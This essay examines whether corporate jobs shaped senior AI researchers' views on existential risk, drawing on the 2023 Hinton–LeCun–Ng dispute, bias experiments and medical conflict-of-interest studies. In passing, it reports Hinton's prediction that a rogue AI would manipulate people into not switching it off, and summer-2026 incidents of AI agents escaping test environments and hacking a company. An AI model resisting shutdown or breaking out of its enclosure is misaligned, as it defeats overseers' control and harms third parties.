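# Did corporate roles shape senior AI researchers' skepticism about existential risk?

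## The researchers, their jobs and the dispute of October 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Senior AI researchers disagree about it more than is usual in a technical field. Some of the people who invented today's methods think the danger is real and possibly near, while others with much the same training consider it science fiction. Many of these researchers have worked for large technology companies or founded their own, and critics on each side have said that money explains the other side's opinion.

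Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng come up often in that argument. Hinton, who warns of existential risk from AI, left Google in 2023. LeCun, who dismisses the risk, spent twelve years as a senior scientist at Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021. Ng, who also dismisses it, founds and funds AI companies.

The best-known expression of the worry is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name heads the list of signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, also signed, as Business Insider noted. Much of the later suspicion comes from this overlap between worried scientists and the heads of companies building the technology.

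### What each of them believes

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work with LeCun and with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. He expects AI to overtake people at everything. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, he gave the timing as "the next few to 20 years" and then added "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*. He fears losing control of such systems. Three weeks before the dispute of October 2023, he predicted that a rogue AI would learn to manipulate people into not switching it off, as Hogg reported in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (2023).

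LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was also untroubled by a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and, in one case, hacked another company. He blamed the people who had built "leaky and horribly designed" enclosures. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction*, recorded the more general reasons he gave in Seoul later that month. He argued that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually across many fields. He thought that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

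Ng objects mostly to the quality of the argument for extinction risk. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, an October 2023 letter in his newsletter The Batch, he described seeking out people who feared extinction and asking them how it would happen. Some imagined a criminal using AI to make a bioweapon. Others imagined an AI system accidentally driving humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found these answers "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He conceded that he could not prove AI would never cause extinction, but compared this to being unable to prove that radio signals from Earth would never bring hostile aliens. In September 2026 he was still calling the warnings science fiction, as Constantin reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

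LeCun has made predictions about how the technology will develop, which could turn out to be wrong, whereas Ng mainly holds that those who warn of existential risk have not made their case.

### Their posts

| Researcher | Company posts | University | Position in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, part-time, 2013 to late April 2023 (public on 1 May) | Toronto, emeritus | Had left Google six months earlier |
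| Yann LeCun | Facebook/Meta, December 2013 to the end of 2025; then executive chairman of AMI Labs | New York University since 2003 | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Andrew Ng | Google Brain, 2011–2012; Baidu, 2014–2017; his own ventures, among them Coursera (2012), DeepLearning.AI (2017) and AI Fund (2018) | Stanford, adjunct professor | Running and funding his own companies |

Hinton came to Google through its 2013 purchase of DNNresearch, a company he had founded with two students (Fortune, 2023). On Monday 1 May 2023 he confirmed that he had resigned the week before, according to the Daily Times, though most accounts date his departure to May, when it became public. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected Google.

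LeCun never gave up his professorship, and he continued to teach at New York University after joining Facebook as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). He ran FAIR for five years and was chief AI scientist for seven. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes. The Decoder reported that Meta would remain a partner of the startup after he left.

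No large company employed Ng by 2023. He had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and later served as chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, but he left both companies years before the dispute. Any financial interest he had in the question would have come from his stakes in Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which teach people online, many of them about AI, and in AI Fund, which builds and backs startups.

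### The exchange

The dispute was quite new. LeCun had spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s. VentureBeat recalled that as late as 2022 the two were defending deep learning together against Gary Marcus and other critics who said it had "hit a wall". Ng's response to the extinction statement of May 2023 was also mild. In his letter *Existential Risk?*, published the following week, he wrote that the signatories included scientists he really respected, and he called for a conversation about realistic risks.

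By the autumn, governments were considering rules for AI, including a proposal to require a license for large models. Open-weight models, usually called open source in this debate, are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A license requirement would be a heavy burden on their developers, who can't control who uses a model after releasing it. Meta was giving its Llama models away in this form, while OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. A researcher's opinion on extinction was therefore relevant to which companies the law would favor.

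Ng wrote on 25 October, in the Halloween letter already quoted, that he believed many people who feared extinction were sincere, but he thought others had "a significant financial incentive to spread fear". He said individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise money, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. He also accused some lobbyists for large companies of talking up the danger so that governments would license large models, and said some of those companies would rather not compete with open source.

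Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, had just joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing that companies and governments devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Then, over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, LeCun wrote in posts that Futurism quoted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to protect established companies from competitors.

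An interview that Ng gave to the *Australian Financial Review* turned this into a public row. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". He said that combining the bad idea of extinction with the bad idea of burdensome licensing produced a "massively, colossally dumb" policy proposal, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). News outlets summarized this as a charge that Big Tech was "lying", which fairly reflects the mood, but the sentences they quoted from Ng do not contain that word. He described a motive for spreading fear, but some of the people spreading it could also have been afraid themselves.

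LeCun used the word "lying" anyway, posting that at least one "Big Tech company" was "open sourcing AI models and not lying about AI existential risk". He meant Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. He then retreated somewhat, writing "Lying is a big word that I haven't used". This was true only in the sense that he had not directly called any named person a liar. He now granted that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", but said he thought they were wrong. In his view, an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to think that they could be trusted with AI and the general public could not. He thought it also led them to believe that superhuman AI was imminent and would share all the characteristics of current large language models (LLMs), the systems that run today's chatbots and are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

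That second post is a better guide to his position than the first. In it he drops the charge of dishonesty, and instead calls other people vain and makes a technical claim about LLMs. An engineer could check the technical claim but not the one about vanity.

Hinton replied to Ng on X on 31 October, writing that Ng was claiming that the idea of extinction by AI "is a big-tech conspiracy". He offered a "datapoint" that did not fit the theory: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) includes the full text and LeCun's reply. LeCun wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key". He said these people hoped to shield their own companies by getting openly shared research, code and models banned.

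Hinton's datapoint, that he gave up a company post in order to warn of extinction, would be a serious problem for the claim that everyone who gives such warnings does so for a company's benefit. Ng's claim was somewhat weaker. He had written only six days earlier that many of the worried were sincere, and his complaint was about what large companies did with the fear. As LeCun's "inadvertently" implies, a company can exploit a warning that a scientist gives honestly. Hinton's departure is evidence about his own motives, but very little evidence about why Altman or Hassabis signed the same statement, or about what their lobbyists were asking for.

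The two old colleagues also argued briefly about the substance. LeCun had asked whether open source could have prevented Skynet, the AI that takes over in the *Terminator* films, from winning. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", Hinton joked in reply, in a post that Benzinga reported. The disagreement was real, and neither position depends on who employs the man holding it. LeCun feared that a few companies would control AI, which wide access would remedy, while Hinton was comparing AI to a weapon, which wide access would make more dangerous.

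Elon Musk, responding to Ng's comments, wrote that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, not in "some startup in a garage". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products and strengthen its position. Her view resembles Ng's on this point, but critics like her usually want more attention to harms that AI is already causing, such as copyright theft and lost jobs. Ng, in a written statement to a US Senate forum that year, supported rules for particular applications, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, but called regulating the technology itself "ill-advised".

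The dispute did not end the friendships. Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and stay good friends. The friendships give context to the harsher posts. These men had known one another for many years, and neither Ng nor LeCun suggested that Hinton himself was issuing warnings for money.

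### Interests on both sides

Ng and LeCun attributed the warnings, or at least the companies' part in them, to commercial interest. Critics soon made the same kind of argument against the two men, pointing out that LeCun worked for the company with the most to gain from free distribution of models and that Ng had investments of his own. Hinton did not mention either man's motives in his post, but he relied on the same premise, because his departure from Google counts as evidence only if a Google salary might otherwise have affected what he said.

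The dispute was still going nearly three years later, when Hinton and Ng shared the stage in Las Vegas in August 2026. Ng again accused the leading AI companies of fearmongering, this time to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Hinton told the audience that "all industries would like not to be regulated" and gave tobacco as the example, according to Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. Both men were pointing to corporate interests, Ng to explain the alarm about AI and Hinton to explain the resistance to regulation. They could both be right, because interests can differ between companies and between departments of the same company.

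An incentive explanation is the claim that a person holds or states a view because it benefits their career, finances or standing. Such claims are easy to make but hard to test. In October 2023, Meta gained from open models, and its chief AI scientist argued in posts that open models were safe and that fears of extinction were mistaken. He would have written the same posts whether his employer had shaped his opinion or he had reached it himself and then found a company that suited it. The posts alone therefore can't show an outsider whether his job explains his view.

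## How a job can affect an expert's view, and how far to discount it

The suspicion that vested interests drive skepticism about AI predates the 2023 dispute. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, distinguished two kinds of skepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Intellectual skepticism aims to understand the question better, while politicized skepticism has another aim, such as keeping regulators away. His main precedent for politicized skepticism was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer.

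Baum found little of this in AI at the time. The skeptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued in a scholarly tone, and of 45 projects then trying to build AI with general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks. But he thought the conditions for it were good, because the computer scientists who know most about the danger are also the people who would build the technology. He compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

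He also noticed a motive unrelated to companies. AI research had lost funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, after its grand predictions failed, and some academics disliked talk of superintelligence because they feared another collapse in funding. A professor with no corporate post could therefore have a reason to dismiss the idea. Baum also allowed that a company might do the opposite and voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

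Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who considers the danger serious, made the charge more bluntly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He called the conflict of interest among AI developers "unquestionable" and said any ethics panel would flag it. He also quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Yet conflict of interest comes last in his list of reasons for skepticism, after others such as being an expert in the wrong branch of AI, not having read the literature, and having met only weak versions of the case for worry. The list assumes that the skeptics are mistaken, and a skeptic could easily draw up a similar one for researchers whose careers depend on the danger.

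Sinclair's remark is about understanding, but a salary might affect other things too. A critic who says that a researcher's job "explains" his view could mean at least five things, and they lead to different expectations about what the researcher will say after he leaves the job.

### Five ways a job can matter

**Self-censorship** is withholding a view because of one's position, without being told to. Hinton described this kind of worry when he said he left Google to speak freely. The job changes what the person says in public but not what they believe. After the person leaves, their public statements should therefore change quickly and match what friends and colleagues had already heard in private. If nobody had heard anything similar in private, self-censorship is a poor explanation.

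An employer can also use a contract to keep people from criticizing it after they leave, when they would otherwise be expected to speak more freely. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise bound both sides. Before the report, outsiders who saw few former employees criticizing OpenAI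 could easily have assumed that the rest were content.

The law now gives such speech some protection. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 covers employees who work on safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors, or use contracts to stop them from reporting one. The European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. Neither law does much for a former employee who has no breach or specific danger to report but wants to say on television that AI might lead to human extinction. Whether former employees can say so still depends largely on what they signed.

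**Motivated reasoning** is unknowingly weighing evidence in favor of the conclusion one would like to be true. It changes what a person believes, so he is sincere when he states his view. A standard example is an accountant who hopes to keep a client and finds the client's doubtful bookkeeping acceptable. Leaving a job removes the pressure, but the person still remembers the arguments he collected there and may have repeated them in public for years. His belief may change back slowly or not at all.

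**Selection** occurs when people choose, get or keep jobs that fit views they already hold. A pacifist engineer is unlikely to apply to a missile manufacturer, and would probably not rise far in one. In AI, selection can work in both directions, since a researcher who fears the technology might refuse a job at a leading laboratory or might take it in the hope of making the work safer. If selection explains why a person's opinion fits their job, leaving the job won't change the opinion. The person should also have expressed it before taking the job, which an outsider can often check.

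A job also brings **exposure** to particular colleagues and evidence. A researcher in a laboratory where nobody works on AI safety may know the worry mainly from films and bad newspaper articles, and could be one of Yampolskiy's skeptics who have heard only the weaker arguments. But exposure can also make a view better informed. Someone who has used a powerful model months before its release knows something that outsiders don't, and perhaps deserves more attention for it. After a change of job, exposure should gradually shift the person's view, in either direction, toward whatever the new colleagues and evidence suggest.

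**Amplification** occurs when a company gives a platform to people whose views suit it. It can invite them to speak at its events, put them in front of journalists and send them to testify. The public then hears a slanted sample of views, even though nobody has changed their mind or held anything back. Baum's paper describes how ExxonMobil professed doubt about climate change in its campaigns while its own scientists confirmed the science. A person who leaves such a platform will probably keep saying the same thing to a smaller audience, while the company looks for another speaker. Someone who was famous before the company hired them would lose little of their audience.

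None of the five requires anyone to lie. That matters for the quarrel of October 2023, in which the word "lying" caused most of the offense. A researcher who denies lying may be right and still hold a view that his job helped to produce.

Departures are useful evidence, but they are harder to interpret than these predictions suggest. People who leave one company usually join or found another, and many keep shares in the old one. LeCun's exit from Meta at the end of 2025 is a natural test, but he went straight on to a company of his own. An expert who keeps the same view after leaving may have been selected for it, may still be engaged in motivated reasoning, or may have had good reasons all along. A sudden change is more informative, because only self-censorship clearly predicts it.

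### Experiments that assign the job at random

Most of the direct evidence concerns motivated reasoning. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied it by assigning people to roles at random, which nobody can do with AI researchers. If two groups start out alike, read the same material, and then disagree in the direction of their assigned sides, the assignment must have caused the disagreement.

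Babcock and Loewenstein ran a series of such experiments with colleagues, using a mock lawsuit, and reviewed them in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In the version described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and every five minutes without an agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed, the payment was set by a judge who had read the same file. The judge had already awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this. Before bargaining, they guessed the award and were rewarded for a good guess.

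Both sides had the same information and a reason to be accurate. In the 26 pairs that went straight to bargaining, the plaintiffs' guesses were still about $21,800 higher than the defendants' on average, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each side first had to write down the weaknesses of its own case. Their guesses differed by only about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle.

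Warning people about the bias had not worked in earlier trials. Babcock and colleagues noted that disputants who learned of it expected to see it in their opponent but thought themselves immune. The posts of October 2023 show a similar pattern.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the experiment, from 1995, varied when students learned which side they were on. The idea, as Autor (2006) explained in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was that people find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change a fair estimate they have already made. Students who learned their role before reading the file settled less often than students who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory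 and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their statistical analysis shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect, although they still judged the replication a success.

If the order does matter, a scientist who had thought hard about extinction before joining a company should be less affected by the job than one who first considered the question while working there.

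A legal experiment found a larger effect. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who held a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. The students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the judge. Afterwards they predicted which side would really win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 percent of the judges. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case, and those who had received their role five days ahead showed about the same gap. Asking some of them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

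Spamann preferred to call this role-induced bias, because earlier research had found that it continues after people give up the role and no longer have a motive. That is why we might expect a belief to revert slowly, if at all, after a job ends. But his result is also compatible with most people being unaffected. A gap of 30 percentage points could arise if 70 percent of the students judged the case on its merits and the other 30 percent favored the side they had represented.

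These students may have believed their predictions or may just have stayed in character. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to tell the two apart by collecting public and private judgments from the same people. In one experiment, 112 people in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first gave their clients a valuation that both sides could see, then gave the experimenters a private one. They received extra money if the private valuation was close to $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

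Most agents still favored their client's side at this point, when an agent who was merely saying what the client wanted to hear would have stopped. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Many admitted that their role might have influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, although those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

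Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private bias between agents who earned a flat fee, agents who earned more if their client got a better price, and agents who hoped for future business from the client. In a further experiment all the agents earned a flat fee, and the two sides still disagreed by more than $5 million. Working on somebody's behalf was apparently enough to bias them. This is a problem for the usual way of arguing about AI researchers' bias, which is to look at their salary and shares. A scientist who takes no money from a company but thinks of himself as being on its side could be as biased as one with stock options.

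Professionals show the same tendency, though the best evidence from Moore and colleagues shows a modest effect. They gave 139 working auditors five difficult accounting cases. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who read that they worked for an outside investor. When the auditors had to supply their own valuations, the difference was not statistically significant. These auditors had good reason to be careful, because all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

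Listing the weaknesses of one's own side reduced bias in the business students, but it does not work for everybody. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, found that it made law students' predictions less biased but left their ideas of a fair settlement as biased as before. They also cited research in which it had not worked for practicing lawyers with real cases. In their own sample of 468 students, those who most disliked ambiguity were the most biased. So people differ in how much a role affects them, and we cannot infer from an experiment's average how much it affected a particular scientist.

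### Medicine, where experts have real ties

Medical researchers, unlike the students in these experiments, have real careers and sponsors. The case closest to the argument about AI concerned rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. According to the review article *Thiazolidinediones*, Nissen and Wolski combined the results of 42 trials in 2007 and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent, with a margin of error from 3 to 98 percent. Within weeks, the same journal published an interim analysis of a large trial that did not find the increase. Experts read the same two papers and came to opposite conclusions, often with some passion, in a controversy described by NEJM Clinician.

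Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, studied 202 articles that commented on one or both of two papers about the heart risks of rosiglitazone, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug. They compared the authors' positions with their financial ties. Of the authors who defended the drug's safety, 90 percent had ties to GlaxoSmithKline and 6 percent had no industry ties, according to Fierce Pharma's *BMJ Avandia supporters had ties to Glaxo*. About three quarters of the critics had no ties to any maker of diabetes drugs.

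Some authors on the other side also had financial ties. The Independent's *Scientists' financial conflicts of interest may skew drug debate* reported that 29 articles strongly recommended switching patients to a rival drug, Actos, and that authors with links to Eli Lilly, which had an interest in Actos, wrote 25 of them. A warning about a competitor's product can serve a company's interests as much as praise for its own.

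These strong associations show only how many of the drug's defenders had taken money from its maker. To judge the word of a paid expert, a reader would need to know how many of those who took the money went on to defend the drug. A survey of published articles also cannot separate the five mechanisms. GlaxoSmithKline may have changed some minds, but it may also have hired doctors who already liked the drug (selection) or helped its admirers to publish (amplification).

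Sponsored drug trials show a similar pattern. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found that trials of rosiglitazone and its rival tended to favor the sponsor's drug, and that a drug got less favorable results when a competitor was paying. The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. They did not look worse by the usual measures of quality, so checking only those measures would not have revealed the problem.

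Reviews of other people's research leave more room for judgment, and the association between authors' interests and their conclusions can be larger in them. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* noted that reviews of research on sugary drinks were five times as likely to report no link with weight gain when their authors had industry conflicts of interest. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but it would make sense for interests to matter more where data constrain an author less, and data hardly constrain forecasts about superhuman AI.

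### What does not carry over to AI

In each of these studies, the researchers had something to measure bias against. The mock lawsuit had a judge's award, and the company had a professional valuation. The law students had no correct answer, but their roles were assigned at random, so a systematic difference between the two sides was enough to prove that at least one was biased. Forecasts of extinction have no known correct answer, and LeCun was not randomly assigned to Meta. If researchers at companies turn out to be less worried than researchers at universities, that difference alone will not show who is biased, or whether anyone is.

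A researcher with forty years in the field also has far more knowledge to weigh against the role than a student who argues a case for ten minutes, so the role should matter less. But the researcher has held the role for years, has friends at work, and has defended the position in public under his own name. The experiments don't show whether his knowledge or these ties to the role have more effect.

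The largest difference is probably that a drug maker's interest is obvious and an AI company's is not. GlaxoSmithKline wanted doctors to think rosiglitazone was safe. An AI company might want the public to think its product is harmless, or it might want investors to think the product is immensely powerful and governments to restrict its smaller competitors. Anyone who claims that a job has biased a researcher must first establish which view the employer prefers, and for AI companies that is disputed.

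The modest conclusion that carries over is that honest, intelligent people quickly come to lean toward the side they work for and can't accurately report how far. A researcher's assurance that his employer doesn't influence his opinion is therefore weak evidence, even when he means it. The same applies to assurances from someone who warns of extinction on behalf of an organization founded to prevent it.

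### Arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin rather than its content. LeCun argues that AI improves too gradually for a sudden takeover. Whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on who pays him, and a critic who responds by citing his work for Meta has not answered it. Similarly, anyone can check Ng's complaint that the extinction scenarios are vague by reading the scenarios.

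The later history of rosiglitazone is a warning against assuming that experts with conflicts of interest are wrong. Wang and colleagues found such conflicts among the drug's defenders, and when US regulators restricted it in 2010, a reader could have concluded that the defenders were wrong as well as compromised. In 2013 the regulators lifted most of the restrictions, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the increase in heart attacks. The defenders may therefore have been right on the main question despite their conflicts.

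But people rarely rely on arguments alone. Most of those who heard in 2023 that Hinton was worried could not assess his reasons, and gave weight to the fact that he in particular was worried. They were relying on testimony, and a speaker's motives matter there because testimony is useful only if the speaker's opinion follows the evidence. Courts allow for this when they let a lawyer ask who is paying an expert witness. They also give special weight to a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker's own interests if people believed it.

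In practice, the distinction is less tidy, because most arguments about AI contain some testimony. When LeCun says that progress will be gradual, a reader with no background in the field has to take part of this on trust, and so has reason to ask about his role at Meta. An interested expert may also give only sound arguments but leave out the good ones on the other side. Participants in the lawsuit experiment went wrong in this way. Hippel and Hoeppner found that participants' lopsided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role on the chance of settling. A reader can correct for a one-sided argument by hearing the other side, but not by ignoring the argument.

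### How large the discount should be

Invented numbers can help show how a conflict of interest affects testimony. Suppose an independent expert would dismiss the risk with probability 0.2 if it is real and 0.7 if it is not. A dismissal is then 3.5 times as likely if the risk is not real (0.7 divided by 0.2), so a listener who hears one should become much less worried. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 would make the dismissal worthless as evidence, because the expert would be equally likely to dismiss the risk whether or not it was real.

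Now suppose the expert takes a job that makes her dismiss the risk half the time whatever the evidence, and otherwise she says what she would have said anyway. She then dismisses the risk with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if it is not. The ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.4, so her dismissal is still evidence against the risk, but weak evidence.

She can give a warning only when her job has not determined what she says. The probability of a warning is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the risk is real and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if it is not. Both figures are half those of an independent expert, so their ratio is the same, about 2.7. The job therefore makes warnings rarer but no less credible. The last column of the table shows how each statement would change the estimate of a listener who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the risk was real.

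| What the listener hears | Probability if the risk is real | Probability if it is not | Listener's estimate moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert dismisses the risk | 0.20 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Employee dismisses the risk | 0.60 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Independent expert warns | 0.80 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Employee warns | 0.40 | 0.15 | 40% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the job decides the expert's view half the time. For the law students, the share was about 30 percent, assuming the rest were unbiased. At 30 percent, the ratio for a dismissal is about 1.8, and at 90 percent it is barely above 1. Nobody knows the share for senior AI researchers, and it presumably differs from person to person.

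Further dismissals of existential risk by employees of the same company add limited evidence. If the employees' errors were independent of one another, between three and four employees would carry as much weight as one independent expert. But an employer that influences one employee is likely to influence the others in the same direction, so the real number is higher, and possibly no number would be enough.

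The example describes motivated reasoning, or a job that obliges people to say certain things. Other mechanisms call for different discounts. Under pure self-censorship, for instance, a worried employee keeps quiet half the time but never pretends to be unworried. Dismissals of the risk then come only from employees who are sincerely unworried, so they keep their full ratio of 3.5. Listeners should treat silence as a sign of worry, because only worried employees have a reason to stay quiet. Critics who discount what a company's scientists say because they can't speak freely are confusing self-censorship with motivated reasoning or an obligation to say certain things.

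Amplification can do more damage than either, even when the speakers are honest. If a company has ten experts who judge independently, its press office can put forward one who dismisses the risk. If the risk is real and each expert has a 20 percent chance of dismissing it, the chance that at least one will do so is 89 percent (1 minus 0.8 to the tenth power). If the risk is not real, the chance is nearly 100 percent. That is only about 1.1 times as high, so hearing from this expert tells the public almost nothing about whether the risk is real. However, amplification is no reason to discount a scientist whose opinion the public would have heard anyway. Similarly for selection, if someone held a view before the job and would have published it without the job, the job is no reason to discount it.

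This calculation assumes that the employer would like the risk dismissed. If the job instead produced warnings half the time, the same arithmetic would reduce the employee's warning to a ratio of about 1.4 and leave her dismissal at full weight. Ng uses this reasoning against the big AI companies and the critics use it against LeCun, but they disagree about which employers gain from fear.

There is also a case for starting with a lower ratio for everyone. A 2023 forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, discussed a friend of the writer who had changed his mind about AI risk largely because of Hinton, and argued that he had changed it too much. The post gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun some credit for being right about neural networks when most of their field was wrong, but pointed out that they, like nearly everyone else, had failed to predict the speed of recent progress.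 It concluded that no one has the kind of authority about superhuman AI that climatologists have about warming.

Suppose an independent expert dismisses the risk with probability 0.4 if it is real and 0.5 if it is not. Dismissal is then only 1.25 times as likely if the risk is not real. If a job leads the expert to dismiss the risk in half of cases, and the expert judges independently in the rest, that ratio falls to 1.07. On these figures, a listener who learns that the expert works for Meta, or has just left Google, has hardly any reason to change their estimate of the risk.

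## Why Hinton left Google, and what it shows about silence

Many people believe Hinton had to quit Google to tell the truth, but in 2025 he called that story a myth. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) described him as "free of any employment restrictions", and Startup Daily wrote that he could now speak without Google's executives "breathing down his neck". From this version of events, people who distrust LeCun's assurances can easily conclude that scientists who still work for large technology companies are not free to say what they think.

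### His accounts from 2023 to 2025

Hinton told the New York Times in an interview published on 1 May 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023), that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He had given notice in April. On the Thursday before the article appeared, he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but he would not say publicly what they had discussed.

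Hinton objected to the article the same day in a post, which Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced. He complained that Metz had implied he left in order to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which had "acted very responsibly". He told MIT Technology Review much the same thing that week, adding that he could not do this "as long as I'm paid by Google", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*.

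Hinton gave The Spectator a longer answer soon after the news broke. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he called his reasons "complicated". He was 75, and said he found technical work harder because he had to remember so many fine details. He also wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought this would be "much more credible if I'm not there". Finally, he said there was "inevitable self-censorship" in working for any organization, even one that doesn't tell its staff what to say.

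Hinton left Google partly so that he could praise the company more credibly, because he assumed that listeners would discount an employee's good opinion of his employer. Most retellings omit this reason, which doesn't fit the popular version of his departure.

On 3 May he spoke by video at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He again began with his age and his failing memory when programming, then said he had recently changed his mind about how AI compares with the brain. Near the end he said a professor he thought highly of had urged him to speak out because people would listen to him and were "just blind to this danger", according to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*.

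By June 2025, Hinton was describing his departure mainly as a retirement. He told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that he left because he was old and kept making mistakes when he programmed, and that he chose the exact timing so he could speak freely at the MIT conference. He said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and that he could have talked about it there, but "you kind of censor yourself" (transcript in Singju Post, 2025).

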